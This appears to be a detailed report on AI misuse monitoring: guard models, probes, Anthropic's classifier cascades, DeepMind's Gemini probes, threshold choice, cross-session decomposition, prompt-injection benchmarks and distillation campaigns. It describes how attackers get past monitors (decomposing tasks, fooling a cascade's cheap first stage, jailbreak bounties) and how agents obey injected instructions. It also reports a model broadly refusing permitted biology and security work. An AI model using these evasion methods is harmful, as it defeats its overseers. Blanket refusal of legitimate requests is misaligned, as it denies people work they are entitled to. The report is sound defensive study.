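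Lakera Guard's 82% is less bad than it looks, because it refers to harmless requests that the researchers had disguised as jailbreaks. Few ordinary users write that way, and a provider might want to know about those who do. Qwen3Guard's 0.0% needs as much caution, because it comes from only 300 harmless prompts. A monitor that flags none of 300 could still have a true false-positive rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, a service with 10 million exchanges a day would get about 100,000 false flags daily. The benchmark can rule out very bad monitors, but it is too small to show whether a monitor's false-positive rate is low enough for a large service.

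Newer general models mostly flagged fewer harmless prompts without catching more harmful ones, so a provider can't assume that upgrading the judge will reduce misses. In an early run by Waibl and colleagues, one small Mistral model scored a suspiciously high 97%. A related Mistral model had written some of the test prompts, and the score fell to 94% after the researchers had another model reword them.

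Other recent comparisons give conflicting results on which type is better. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that general models flagged 33% of harmless items on average and missed 18% of harmful ones. One guard model, WildGuard, flagged only 13% of harmless items and missed 11% of harmful ones, while another, ShieldGemma, flagged only 4% of harmless items but missed half of the harmful ones. Guard models had trained on some of the test sets, which may have helped them. *Omni-UBench* (2026) tested monitors on text, images, audio and video, and general models took two of the top three places. The results seem to depend heavily on the test material. BELLS-O, for example, left out borderline prompts, where a monitor's definition of harm matters most.

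### How a probe works

A probe avoids the cost of a second language model by using the calculations of the one it monitors. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes long lists of numbers called activations for each token. The probe takes these numbers and turns them into a probability of harm. For a linear probe, the formula is:

*p*ₜ = σ(*w* · *h*ₜ + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

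Here *h*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, and *w* is a list of weights of the same length. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds a constant *b*. The function σ turns this total, called a logit, into a probability between 0 and 1. If there were only two activations, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, the logit would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and the probability about 82%. A real probe may use hundreds of thousands of activations. Developers find *w* and *b* by training on examples labelled harmful or harmless, without changing the language model.

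Running a probe takes very little computation. In an example from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a probe that reads every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters uses about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would use about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many. However, only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so a business that buys access through an API can't add its own probe. A new model also needs a new probe, because its activations are different.

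If a harmful passage takes up 50 of a prompt's 50,000 tokens, it hardly affects the average of the token scores. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared several solutions to this problem in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. One was a moving average that gives half its weight to the newest token's score and half to the previous average, so it rises quickly during a harmful passage. The probe's final score is the highest value this average reaches.

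The researchers trained the probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The probe with simple averaging did worse than the smallest separate classifier, which used 0.6% as much compute as the main model. The probe with the moving average used only about 0.1% and performed between classifiers that used 2% and 9%. Retraining a copy of the model's last layer used about 4% and worked better, performing about as well as a separate classifier that used 25%. The compute figures for the probes and the last layer are illustrative, because Anthropic kept the details of its models secret.

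The researchers pointed out a serious gap in these tests. The jailbreaks in the test set came from people who had attacked other models with other defences. Nobody had run an adaptive test, in which people who know how a defence works try to defeat it. A probe could be weaker than a separate classifier under direct attack, because it depends on the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate.

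### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic had been developing a defence that uses more compute, and later added a probe to it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content that the classifiers should allow or block. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude then generated many prompts and responses for each category, in several languages and in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic used them to train one classifier for prompts and another for outputs.

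The classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. They increased compute use by 23.7%. They also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, but this increase was not statistically significant. In a public trial in February 2025, 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on attacks. Four of them got answers to all eight forbidden questions, one with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on a whole range of questions.

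The first version checked prompts and outputs separately, which was a weakness because the meaning of an answer can depend on the question. "Use the second one, but double the amount" might be about cake or about poison, and a classifier that checks only the output can't distinguish between them. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then checks the response in batches alongside the prompt as the model writes it, so it can stop a response partway through. Testers found serious jailbreaks at less than half the previous rate, but the system used 50% more compute than its predecessor.

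The researchers reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap monitor screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. A false alarm from the cheap monitor then means an extra check and not a refusal, so the provider can set its threshold low. In the final version, a linear probe does this job. When its score passes the threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

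*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Suppose the probe's logit is 2 (a probability of 88%) and the classifier's is −1 (27%). The combined logit is 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65, a probability of about 66%. Whether the system blocks the exchange depends on its threshold. Combining scores helps most when monitors make different mistakes. On a set of past jailbreaks, the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and the probe and classifier together did better than either alone.

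Each training label applied to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token as it arrives. Many harmful conversations begin harmlessly, so ordinary training would teach the probe to rate innocent openings as suspicious. The researchers gave more weight in training to the tokens with the highest scores, so the probe could rate a harmless opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged the logits over 16 tokens, which stopped a single odd token from causing a flag.

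### What a cascade costs

If *c*₁ is the cost of the cheap monitor, *c*₂ that of the expensive one and *f* the share of exchanges passed on, the average cost of checking an exchange is:

cost = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

During a month of live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, which would be 550,000 out of 10 million a day. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as the main model and the classifier costs 25% as much, the cascade costs 0.1% + 0.055 × 25%, or about 1.5% of the main model's cost. The 25% is Anthropic's rough figure for having Claude 3.5 Haiku check Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Running the classifier on every exchange would cost about 17 times as much as the cascade. The saving is smaller if the exchanges passed on are longer than average, because the classifier costs more to run on longer text.

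The same formula explains why replacing a small language model with a probe reduced compute so much. In an earlier cascade, the first monitor was a language model that used a third as much compute as the main classifier and passed on about 10% of exchanges. The cascade's total compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the classifier's, with more than three-quarters going to the first monitor. A probe uses almost no compute, so with 5.5% of exchanges passed on, the total falls to about 0.055. This is nearly eight times less, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. The final system used about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone, partly because the newer classifier itself needed less. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added compute at roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4.

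### How well the new system works

The final system ran in the background on live traffic and flagged 0.05% of it for refusal, without actually refusing anything. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%. But when the researchers rebuilt the first version for comparison, it refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The earlier cascade refused even less, at 0.036%. The system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so classifiers for other subjects would add more false flags.

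To test its resistance to attack, Anthropic offered testers up to $35,000 to find a universal jailbreak. They received access to the protected model, eight questions about such weapons, and examples of how it would grade the answers. Other language models compared each answer with that of an unprotected model, and an answer counted if it had at least half as much of the relevant detail. The researchers called a jailbreak high-risk if it worked on more than five of the eight questions. They ran similar tests on each version:

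| System | Compute cost (rebuilt first version = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Found per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours, and none that got the system to answer all eight questions in enough detail. This partly fills a gap in the 2025 probe study, since people were now attacking a system that included a probe.

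The evidence that the final system is more robust than the others is weak, however, because the tests found so few high-risk jailbreaks. At the rebuilt first version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average. If attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding no more than one. At the earlier cascade's rate, the chance would be nearly 50%. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions between tests, and the versions protected different models. There is much clearer evidence that the final system uses far less computation without an obvious loss of protection.

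A bounty programme can also miss jailbreaks that more skilled attackers would find. No tester in the programme found a universal jailbreak that got full answers past the cascade of two classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind tested probes on a different problem, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks from prompts alone. These requests are hard to detect because legitimate security work often looks like an attack. Kramár and colleagues compared probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash with general models prompted to act as judges. Their preferred probe computes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest result.

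| Share of cases | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | Preferred probe | Probe that averages all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Attacks in short prompts missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
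| Newly disguised attacks missed | 20.7% | 42.5% | 47.6% |

A reasonable-looking probe can fail badly on inputs unlike its training data, as happened with the very long prompts. Some of these contained around a million tokens, mostly harmless code, and the averaging probe missed almost every attack. Some probes that used only the highest token score raised false alarms instead, and one flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

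Unlike Anthropic's cascade, Google's also lets the probe flag an exchange by itself. The cascade clears prompts with very low probe scores, flags those with very high scores, and sends only the rest to a language model. When it sent about 8% of prompts to the language model, it made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone. Another setting also made fewer than Flash, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the exact ranking could change. Google still found the approach good enough to put probes into its public Gemini services.

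Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do little against adaptive attacks. Other monitors have similar trouble. *TRACE* (2026) tested 18 guard models and found that even some of the best lost most of their accuracy on certain disguised requests. A cascade adds another risk, because the more compute-intensive monitor never checks exchanges that the lighter one has cleared, so an attacker who can reliably fool the lighter monitor does not need to fool the other.

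### Choosing the threshold

Developers choose a monitor's threshold in different ways. Anthropic's researchers often started by deciding how many refusals they would accept. They set several classifiers to flag 0.1% of a public collection of real chatbot conversations, then measured how many jailbreaks got through. For the low-compute monitor in their earlier cascade, they instead chose a threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of past attacks.

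Kramár and colleagues gave each kind of error a weight and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted average error rate. False flags on ordinary prompts had a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false flags on harmless security questions 2. Because the weights apply to rates, the importance of a single error depends on how many harmless and harmful exchanges there are. With 10 million harmless exchanges a day and 100 harmful ones, one missed attack raises the miss rate by a whole percentage point, while one false flag barely changes the false-positive rate. One missed attack then counts as much as 10,000 false flags on ordinary prompts. Someone who thinks that is too many or too few would choose a different threshold.

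Claude Fable 5 is an example of how a very cautious choice affects users. When one of its classifiers flags a request, a less capable model usually answers instead. For cybersecurity, Anthropic deliberately set a wide "safety margin", blocking many requests that were probably harmless in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. It expected to block penetration testing, in which companies pay people to attack their systems to find weaknesses, because the request alone does not show whether the company has agreed. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent evaluators could not fully test the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker one.

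Anthropic was even stricter about biology and launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. Moving the threshold alone would have let through more dangerous questions as well as more harmless ones, so the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%, and people could again ask about their symptoms or lab results. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but the company gave no figure for how many it misses.

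Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked on Fable 5, which made it unsuitable for professional biology research. For this kind of work, Anthropic has begun verifying users through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals access to other Claude models with looser biology safeguards. Verified researchers presumably make fewer harmful requests than the general public, so raising the blocking threshold for them should let less harm through than raising it for everyone.

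## Connecting misuse spread over many requests or accounts

Screening exchanges one at a time works only if a single exchange reveals the harm. A single exchange may not reveal it if someone uses decomposition, splitting a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) gives the example of people who applied for remote jobs under false identities. They used language models to draft cover letters and answer interview questions, as honest applicants also do.

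Improving a classifier that sees only the text of each request would not help when harmful and harmless requests read alike. Suppose 10,000 people ask a model for a password-reset email in one day, all in similar words, and one of them wants it for a fraud. The classifier has to flag all of them, with a precision of 0.01%, or flag none and miss the fraud. The fraudster's other requests distinguish them from the other users. Those requests may be earlier in the same conversation, in another session, which is harder to connect, or under another account, which is harder still.

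### What single-exchange screening misses

Brown and colleagues measured how much help people can get through decomposition. From about 4,800 candidates, they kept 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weaker models usually got wrong. A small model without safeguards broke each question into parts, sent the parts to a stronger model and combined the answers. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the original questions but 48% of the parts. The small model correctly answered 45% of the questions, or 51% after the researchers improved the way it divided them. Some of these correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple choice.

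Researchers often compare monitors by their AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A monitor that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that always ranks harmful cases higher has an AUC of 1. The AUC does not depend on the threshold or the base rate, so a high AUC does not guarantee that most flags will be right.

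Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, had an AUC of 0.60 at distinguishing parts of the forbidden questions from parts of permitted ones, and 0.71 on jailbreaks. After the researchers trained it on examples of both attacks, the figures rose to 0.76 and 0.89, so the parts remained much harder to detect than jailbreaks.

Separate sessions make the problem worse, because neither the model nor an ordinary monitor retains information from earlier ones. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) gave nine models the same two harmful tasks in three ways. An attempt succeeded if it produced at least half the components on a checklist. The average success rate was 18.7% when a single prompt contained the whole task, 26% when the parts came one after another in a conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a fresh session. Splitting the task made little difference for two of the models.

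### Rereading a run as it grows

Within one conversation, the obvious remedy is to show the monitor the whole conversation so far each time a message arrives. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that, after each turn, compares the transcript with a fixed set of written safety specifications. When it finds a forbidden pattern, it lists the turns involved, which gives a human reviewer a place to start.

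Rereading is expensive. If a run has *N* messages of equal length, a monitor that reads each message once processes *N* messages. One that rereads the whole run at every step processes

1 + 2 + … + *N* = *N*(*N* + 1) / 2

A monitor that rereads the whole transcript after every message reads 465 messages over a 30-message run, 15.5 times as many as if it read each message once. Over a 72-message run it reads 2,628, or 36.5 times as many. A provider can reduce the cost by running the monitor only after the agent's own messages, or by using a small model as the monitor.

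### The Oxford benchmark

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, Oxford, October 2026) is the most detailed comparison of such monitors. Its benchmark contains about 6,200 synthetic transcripts of an AI agent working with a user and tools. It covers decomposition and prompt injection, in which an outsider hides an instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email, and the agent follows it as though the user had given it.

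The researchers took the outlines of the tasks from two earlier collections and had one model, Gemma 4, write the rest, including the results of every tool call. They produced 582 harmful decomposition runs, 583 harmless counterparts, and another 582 harmful runs with unrelated harmless requests mixed in. The agent obeys the hidden instruction in 1,881 of the 2,828 injection runs and ignores it in the other 947. The remaining 1,644 transcripts are copies of harmful decomposition runs that end with the agent refusing to continue.

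The benchmark records whether and when a monitor flags a run. Each harmful run has a "harm window", which opens when the agent first commits to a harmful action and closes when it carries out the user's or outsider's final goal. In one run, the agent drafts an email at message 14 to trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords. The window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email. The agent then collects the passwords, logs in, and sends stolen financial data to the attacker at message 68, which closes the window. A first flag at message 14 counts as early, and one at message 71 counts as too late.

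Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations, 14 of them general models with different instructions and three based on guard models. Each could flag at most 10% of harmless runs. The table gives results for four configurations that used Gemma 4 as the monitor. The last one first picks out suspicious quotations from the history, then scores only those quotations and the original task.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC, decomposition | AUC, injection | First flag in window, decomposition | First flag in window, injection |
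|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest message; the agent's action | 0.90 | 0.92 | 33% | 62% |
| Whole history; the conversation's content | 0.96 | 0.52 | 17% | No usable threshold |
| Whole history; the agent's latest action | 0.95 | 0.99 | 43% | 95% |
| Quotations from the history; the agent's conduct | 0.95 | 0.99 | 50% | 90% |

The monitor that judged content did best on decomposition and hardly better than chance on injection. Every injection run contains the hidden instruction, so a monitor that reacts to alarming text gives a high score whether or not the agent followed the instruction. When asked to rate only what the agent was doing, the same model did almost as well on decomposition and nearly solved the injection task.

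Guard models had a milder version of this problem. Llama Guard 4's AUC fell from 0.91 on the main set of decomposition runs to 0.80 on injection, and Qwen3Guard's fell from 0.90 to 0.63. Giving Llama Guard the benchmark's list of forbidden behaviour did not improve its injection result.

### Flags that come too early

On decomposition, the action-based monitors in the main comparison raised their first flag inside the window in only 33–50% of harmful runs. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same runs they scored. When they set the thresholds beforehand on separate harmless runs, the range across two monitor models was about 21–40%.

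Nearly all the other flags came before the window, but early flags can be justified. The researchers examined 21 of them and found that 18 marked preparation, such as drafting a fraudulent message or looking for someone's credentials. Two marked steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and one had no good reason behind it. A provider that wants to stop a fraud might find a flag on the draft useful, although it would interrupt some people drafting messages for a training exercise.

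With most of the monitor models, action-based monitors still flagged 28–48% of the copies in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. The monitor that judged content flagged 82–99% with nine of the ten models, often because the refusal itself mentioned the harm. Pramod and colleagues count all these flags as false positives, since the agent never did anything harmful. That makes sense if a flag stops the run, because there was nothing left to stop. But if a flag prompts someone to review the account, a user who has spent 20 messages working towards a fraud may be worth reviewing even though the agent refused.

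The 10% limit on false flags is a more serious obstacle to using these monitors on live traffic, where nearly all runs are harmless. With Gemma 4, no threshold met a 2% limit for five of the six combinations of core monitor and threat. These monitors would therefore fit better as a later stage in a cascade than as the first screen.

The scores also depend on how one model writes. A language model labelled where each decomposition window opens, and when a different model labelled 40 of the runs, it chose the same message in 27. Nobody in the main tests was trying to defeat the monitors. The comparison between judging content and judging actions is more reliable than the exact percentages, because the action-based version did better on injection with every model tested with both versions.

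### Controlling false alarms turn by turn

If a monitor checks every turn and falsely flags 1% of harmless turns, it will flag about 39% of harmless conversations that last 50 turns, assuming the errors are independent. The provider therefore needs to set the threshold based on the false-positive rate for whole conversations.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a simple way to do this in a workshop paper from July. Another model gives the conversation a safety score after each turn, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold λ. To choose λ, the provider takes *n* conversations that people have already judged safe and works out what share of them, *R*(λ), would ever trigger an alarm. It then uses the highest threshold for which

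*n* / (*n* + 1) × *R*(λ) + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest false-alarm rate it will accept. Suppose it has 999 safe conversations and accepts a rate of 1%. The formula allows a threshold that falsely flags up to nine of them. Without the correction for sample size it would allow a tenth if there were 1,000.

The method keeps the false-alarm rate at or below ε on average over the possible calibration samples, but an unlucky sample could still produce a threshold that is too high. A stricter version uses an upper confidence bound in place of the observed rate, so the limit holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, but it tends to catch less misuse. Both guarantees assume that new conversations resemble the ones in the sample. The provider has to calibrate the monitor again if users start to work differently or if it releases a new model.

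The guarantee also covers only false alarms. When Schirmer and colleagues used Llama Guard scores on conversations in which people had tried to make a model misbehave, the monitors' recall stayed below 80%. Recall was close to 100% on another dataset, with a scoring model trained for the task. A more elaborate statistical method caught more of the first set of conversations than the single threshold did, but the threshold raised its alarms earlier. In a related test, the permitted false-alarm rates ranged from 5% to 50%, much higher than a large provider could tolerate. A provider can use the same formula with a limit of 0.05%, but it would need at least 1,999 safe conversations, and a weak scoring model might then catch very little.

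### Following one user across sessions

A user's whole history may be too long for a monitor to reread. Keeping only the latest requests is easy, but after a few weeks of ordinary work the important ones are no longer among them. Brown and colleagues instead gave each user a buffer of up to 30 prompts, which holds the most suspicious ones from the whole history. A classifier that needs little compute scores how suspicious each prompt is, and a language model then checks the buffer for signs that the user is doing something harmful.

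The simulated users had sent between 10 and 400 prompts. When Llama 3 70B was used on the buffer, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the small Llama Guard model, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the buffer helped more with the more capable model. The method depends on the first classifier, because a prompt that looks entirely innocent will not enter the buffer.

Isak and Dressman tried to avoid this dependence by recording what a user has obtained, however innocent each request looked. For their system, Magnet, experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and marks which components they contain, with a 1 or a 0 for each. Magnet combines the sessions so that any component the user has ever obtained stays marked:

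| | Component A | Component B | Component C | Component D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's session | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thursday's session | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Next Tuesday's session | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| User's record | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the threshold is three of the four components, Magnet flags this user on the second Tuesday and can show the reviewer which components to look for.

The researchers compared Magnet with two other monitors on 336 scenarios. A monitor that checked each session separately caught 44.6% of the harmful scenarios, one that read the 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions caught 72.0%, and Magnet caught 75.0%. If half the scenarios were harmful, which fits these percentages, Magnet caught 126 and the second monitor caught 121. A difference of five is too small to establish that Magnet is better, but both caught far more than the monitor that checked sessions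 separately.

On the same assumption, Magnet wrongly flagged six of the 168 harmless scenarios, or 3.6%. If one user in 100,000 were assembling something harmful, that rate would produce nearly 4,800 false flags for every true one. Long histories might lead to more false flags, because a record that only grows will eventually contain many components for anyone who does varied work. A web developer could easily need a login page and code for sending email in the same month. A provider could let old marks expire, but it would then miss slow attacks.

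Magnet can recognise only attacks that experts have described in advance. But its record takes a few bits per component and contains no conversation text, so a provider could in principle keep it after deleting the conversations. A reviewer would then have little evidence to check the flag against.

### Summaries of summaries

Lists of known attacks do not help detect harm that nobody expected. In early 2025, Anthropic described another approach, hierarchical summarisation, which it used to monitor a feature that let Claude operate a computer. This approach uses models to summarise each interaction and then to write an overview of the patterns across many summaries. A reviewer can start with the overview and then check the individual interactions that support it.

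The method reduces a large amount of text to a length that a reviewer can read. A thousand sessions of 5,000 words each come to 5 million words. Summarizing each session in 100 words reduces this to 100,000, and if a second round turns every 50 summaries into one of 200 words, the reviewer reads only 4,000. The method suits harm that comes from repetition, such as a click farm, where people or programs click on advertisements to collect money. One click is harmless, but a summary showing that a thousand sessions do little else is grounds for suspicion.

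Each round of summarising also loses information. Isak and Dressman argue that nobody can know in advance which harmless-looking piece of a decomposed task will matter later. A summary that describes a session as "help with a website" may be accurate but omit the page that completes a fraud. Summaries are therefore better for showing what a user mostly does than for preserving rare details.

### Clustering conversations without reading them

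Anthropic's Clio, which Alex Tamkin and others described in 2024, looks for patterns across many users. A model extracts a short description of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details. Software turns the descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar lists, and groups them into clusters. A model then names each cluster and arranges the clusters into broader topics. Clio drops clusters with too few users or conversations, because a very small cluster might identify someone.

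An analyst can then look at the topics without opening anybody's conversation. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts used similarly structured prompts, so the pattern became visible once Clio grouped them. The minimum cluster size that protects privacy also keeps Clio from finding misuse on a small scale, such as one person working on a weapon.

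More recent cases show why providers want this wider view. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio that ran more than 20 dating apps, filled them with characters played by Claude, and advertised the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 characters exchanged about 2.4 million messages with at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. A monitor would have to notice that thousands of conversations belonged to the same business and then find out how it described itself to customers.

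In another search, Anthropic looked through 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate biology research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have served both medical and harmful purposes. The search depended on stored exchanges and on knowing which accounts belonged to those institutions.

### Comparing a query with earlier ones

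Brown and colleagues note that stateful detection, which judges each query in light of earlier ones, began mostly with image classifiers. An attacker who cannot see inside a classifier may try to fool it by sending thousands of slightly altered copies of a picture to learn how the answers change. Each copy looks like an ordinary picture. In 2020, Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed checking how close each new picture is to the same user's earlier ones.

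Their method uses a neural network, *e*, that turns a picture into a list of numbers, with similar lists for pictures that look alike. For a new picture *x*, it finds the *k* most similar pictures in the user's history and averages the distances:

*d*(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [ |*e*(*x*) − *e*(*x*₁)| + … + |*e*(*x*) − *e*(*x*ₖ)| ]

The system flags the user if *d*(*x*) falls below a threshold. Someone identifying garden plants sends varied pictures, so *d*(*x*) stays high. Because *d*(*x*) is an average over many neighbours, sending the same photograph twice will not cause a flag. A security camera that submits every frame of a video could still cause one, so the provider would need to treat such customers separately.

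The same idea works for text, with some changes. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for near-duplicates of requests that the system has already refused. The refusals matter because people also send many similar requests for harmless reasons, such as polishing a cover letter. This check would catch the hundreds of slight variations used in best-of-N jailbreaking.

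*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) applies similarity to the narrower problem of detecting attempts to extract the hidden instructions a business has given its chatbot. Its system first checks each query for direct attempts. It then adds the remaining queries to a graph that connects similar ones within a session, and looks for groups with unusually strong connections. One design goal is to leave alone people who are only asking follow-up questions.

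Some services cannot identify which user sent a query. *TwinGate* (2026) describes a defence that looks for a harmful purpose spread over separate requests in such untraceable traffic. Without user identities, the monitor may link unrelated requests. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), which proposes a related defence, warns that its defence may block harmless users when it retrieves unrelated queries that together look like a harmful plan.

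### Detecting attempts to copy a model

People can copy much of a model's ability by sending it many queries and training another model on the answers. This leaves a different trace from an attack on an image classifier, because the copier usually asks about a wide range of subjects instead of sending thousands of versions of one query. PRADA, an early detector, measured the distances between a user's queries and flagged the user if those distances didn't follow the usual bell-shaped curve.

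PRADA assumes that each account is either honest or contains a complete attempt at copying. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) drops this assumption and compares a window of recent traffic with earlier windows that contained only normal use. Each window can mix the copier's queries with those of many other users. An alarm therefore indicates a change in the traffic as a whole, and the provider still has to find out which accounts are responsible.

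### Linking accounts

Account linking means working out which accounts the same person or organisation controls. It lets a provider apply the methods above to everything sent from those accounts, and can reveal that a banned user has opened a second account. Isak and Dressman tested Magnet only with a single user ID, but they suggest that payment methods, device fingerprints, authentication tokens and IP addresses could connect accounts. A device fingerprint is a combination of details, such as browser version and screen size, that may identify one machine.

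These signals differ in strength. Two accounts that pay with the same card are probably related, but an IP address may serve one household or a university with 20,000 students. The number of possible pairs makes weak signals especially unreliable. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a signal that matches by chance in one pair in a million would create 500,000 false links. If a second signal were equally rare and independent of the first, requiring both would leave less than one false link on average. But signals are often not independent, since people who share an office may share both a network and a type of computer.

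False links can also chain unrelated accounts together. If account A shares a payment card with B, and B shares an address with C, a program that treats every link as certain will put all three into one group. The combined requests of three unrelated people may then look like a decomposed attack. A provider can reduce this risk by weighting each link and requiring several strong links before it treats a group as one user.

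Several people can also share one account. Anthropic found an account that had helped write a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. The account had a randomly generated email address, and its operators logged in through proxies (intermediary servers that hide where traffic comes from) that a banned network of accounts had also used. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom had written the application. Treating the account's tens of thousands of messages as one user's would have mixed that customer's biology requests with the other customers' requests.

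People who try to evade linking can often do so. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that stopping decomposition across accounts requires further measures, such as reliable identity links, a cost for each new identity or control over how people use the answers.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

The largest published cases of misuse across accounts involve distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. Distillation is a common and legitimate technique when the developer has permission. Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" for covert campaigns to copy a model without it. In September 2026 the company reported campaigns against Claude by seven Chinese AI developers, and it gave figures for five of them:

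| Organisation | Period in 2026 | Exchanges Anthropic observed | Accounts involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

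Much of this traffic was programming and other ordinary tasks, so a classifier for harmful content would have flagged little of it. The volume from each account was not always unusual either. Alibaba's campaign reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or at most about 860 per account. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through its 5,380 accounts over ten days, which is fewer than six per account per day and less than many people use a chatbot. A limit on use per account might have slowed Alibaba, but it would have missed Moonshot.

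Anthropic says it uses metadata and signs of irregular activity to find accounts that belong to proxy services, which resell access to people in countries where Claude is not available. Before acting, it tries to attribute the activity to an organisation so that it can deal with the whole group of accounts together. In the Alibaba case, for example, when Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a shared proxy network was not enough to establish which company was behind a request.

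Anthropic also has classifiers trained to recognise requests that attempt to extract a model's abilities. Alibaba's requests shared a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning. Identical text in requests from thousands of supposedly unrelated customers would be strong evidence of a link between them, although Anthropic does not say whether it connected the accounts this way. If it suspects resale or use from an unsupported country, it can ask the account holder to prove their identity.

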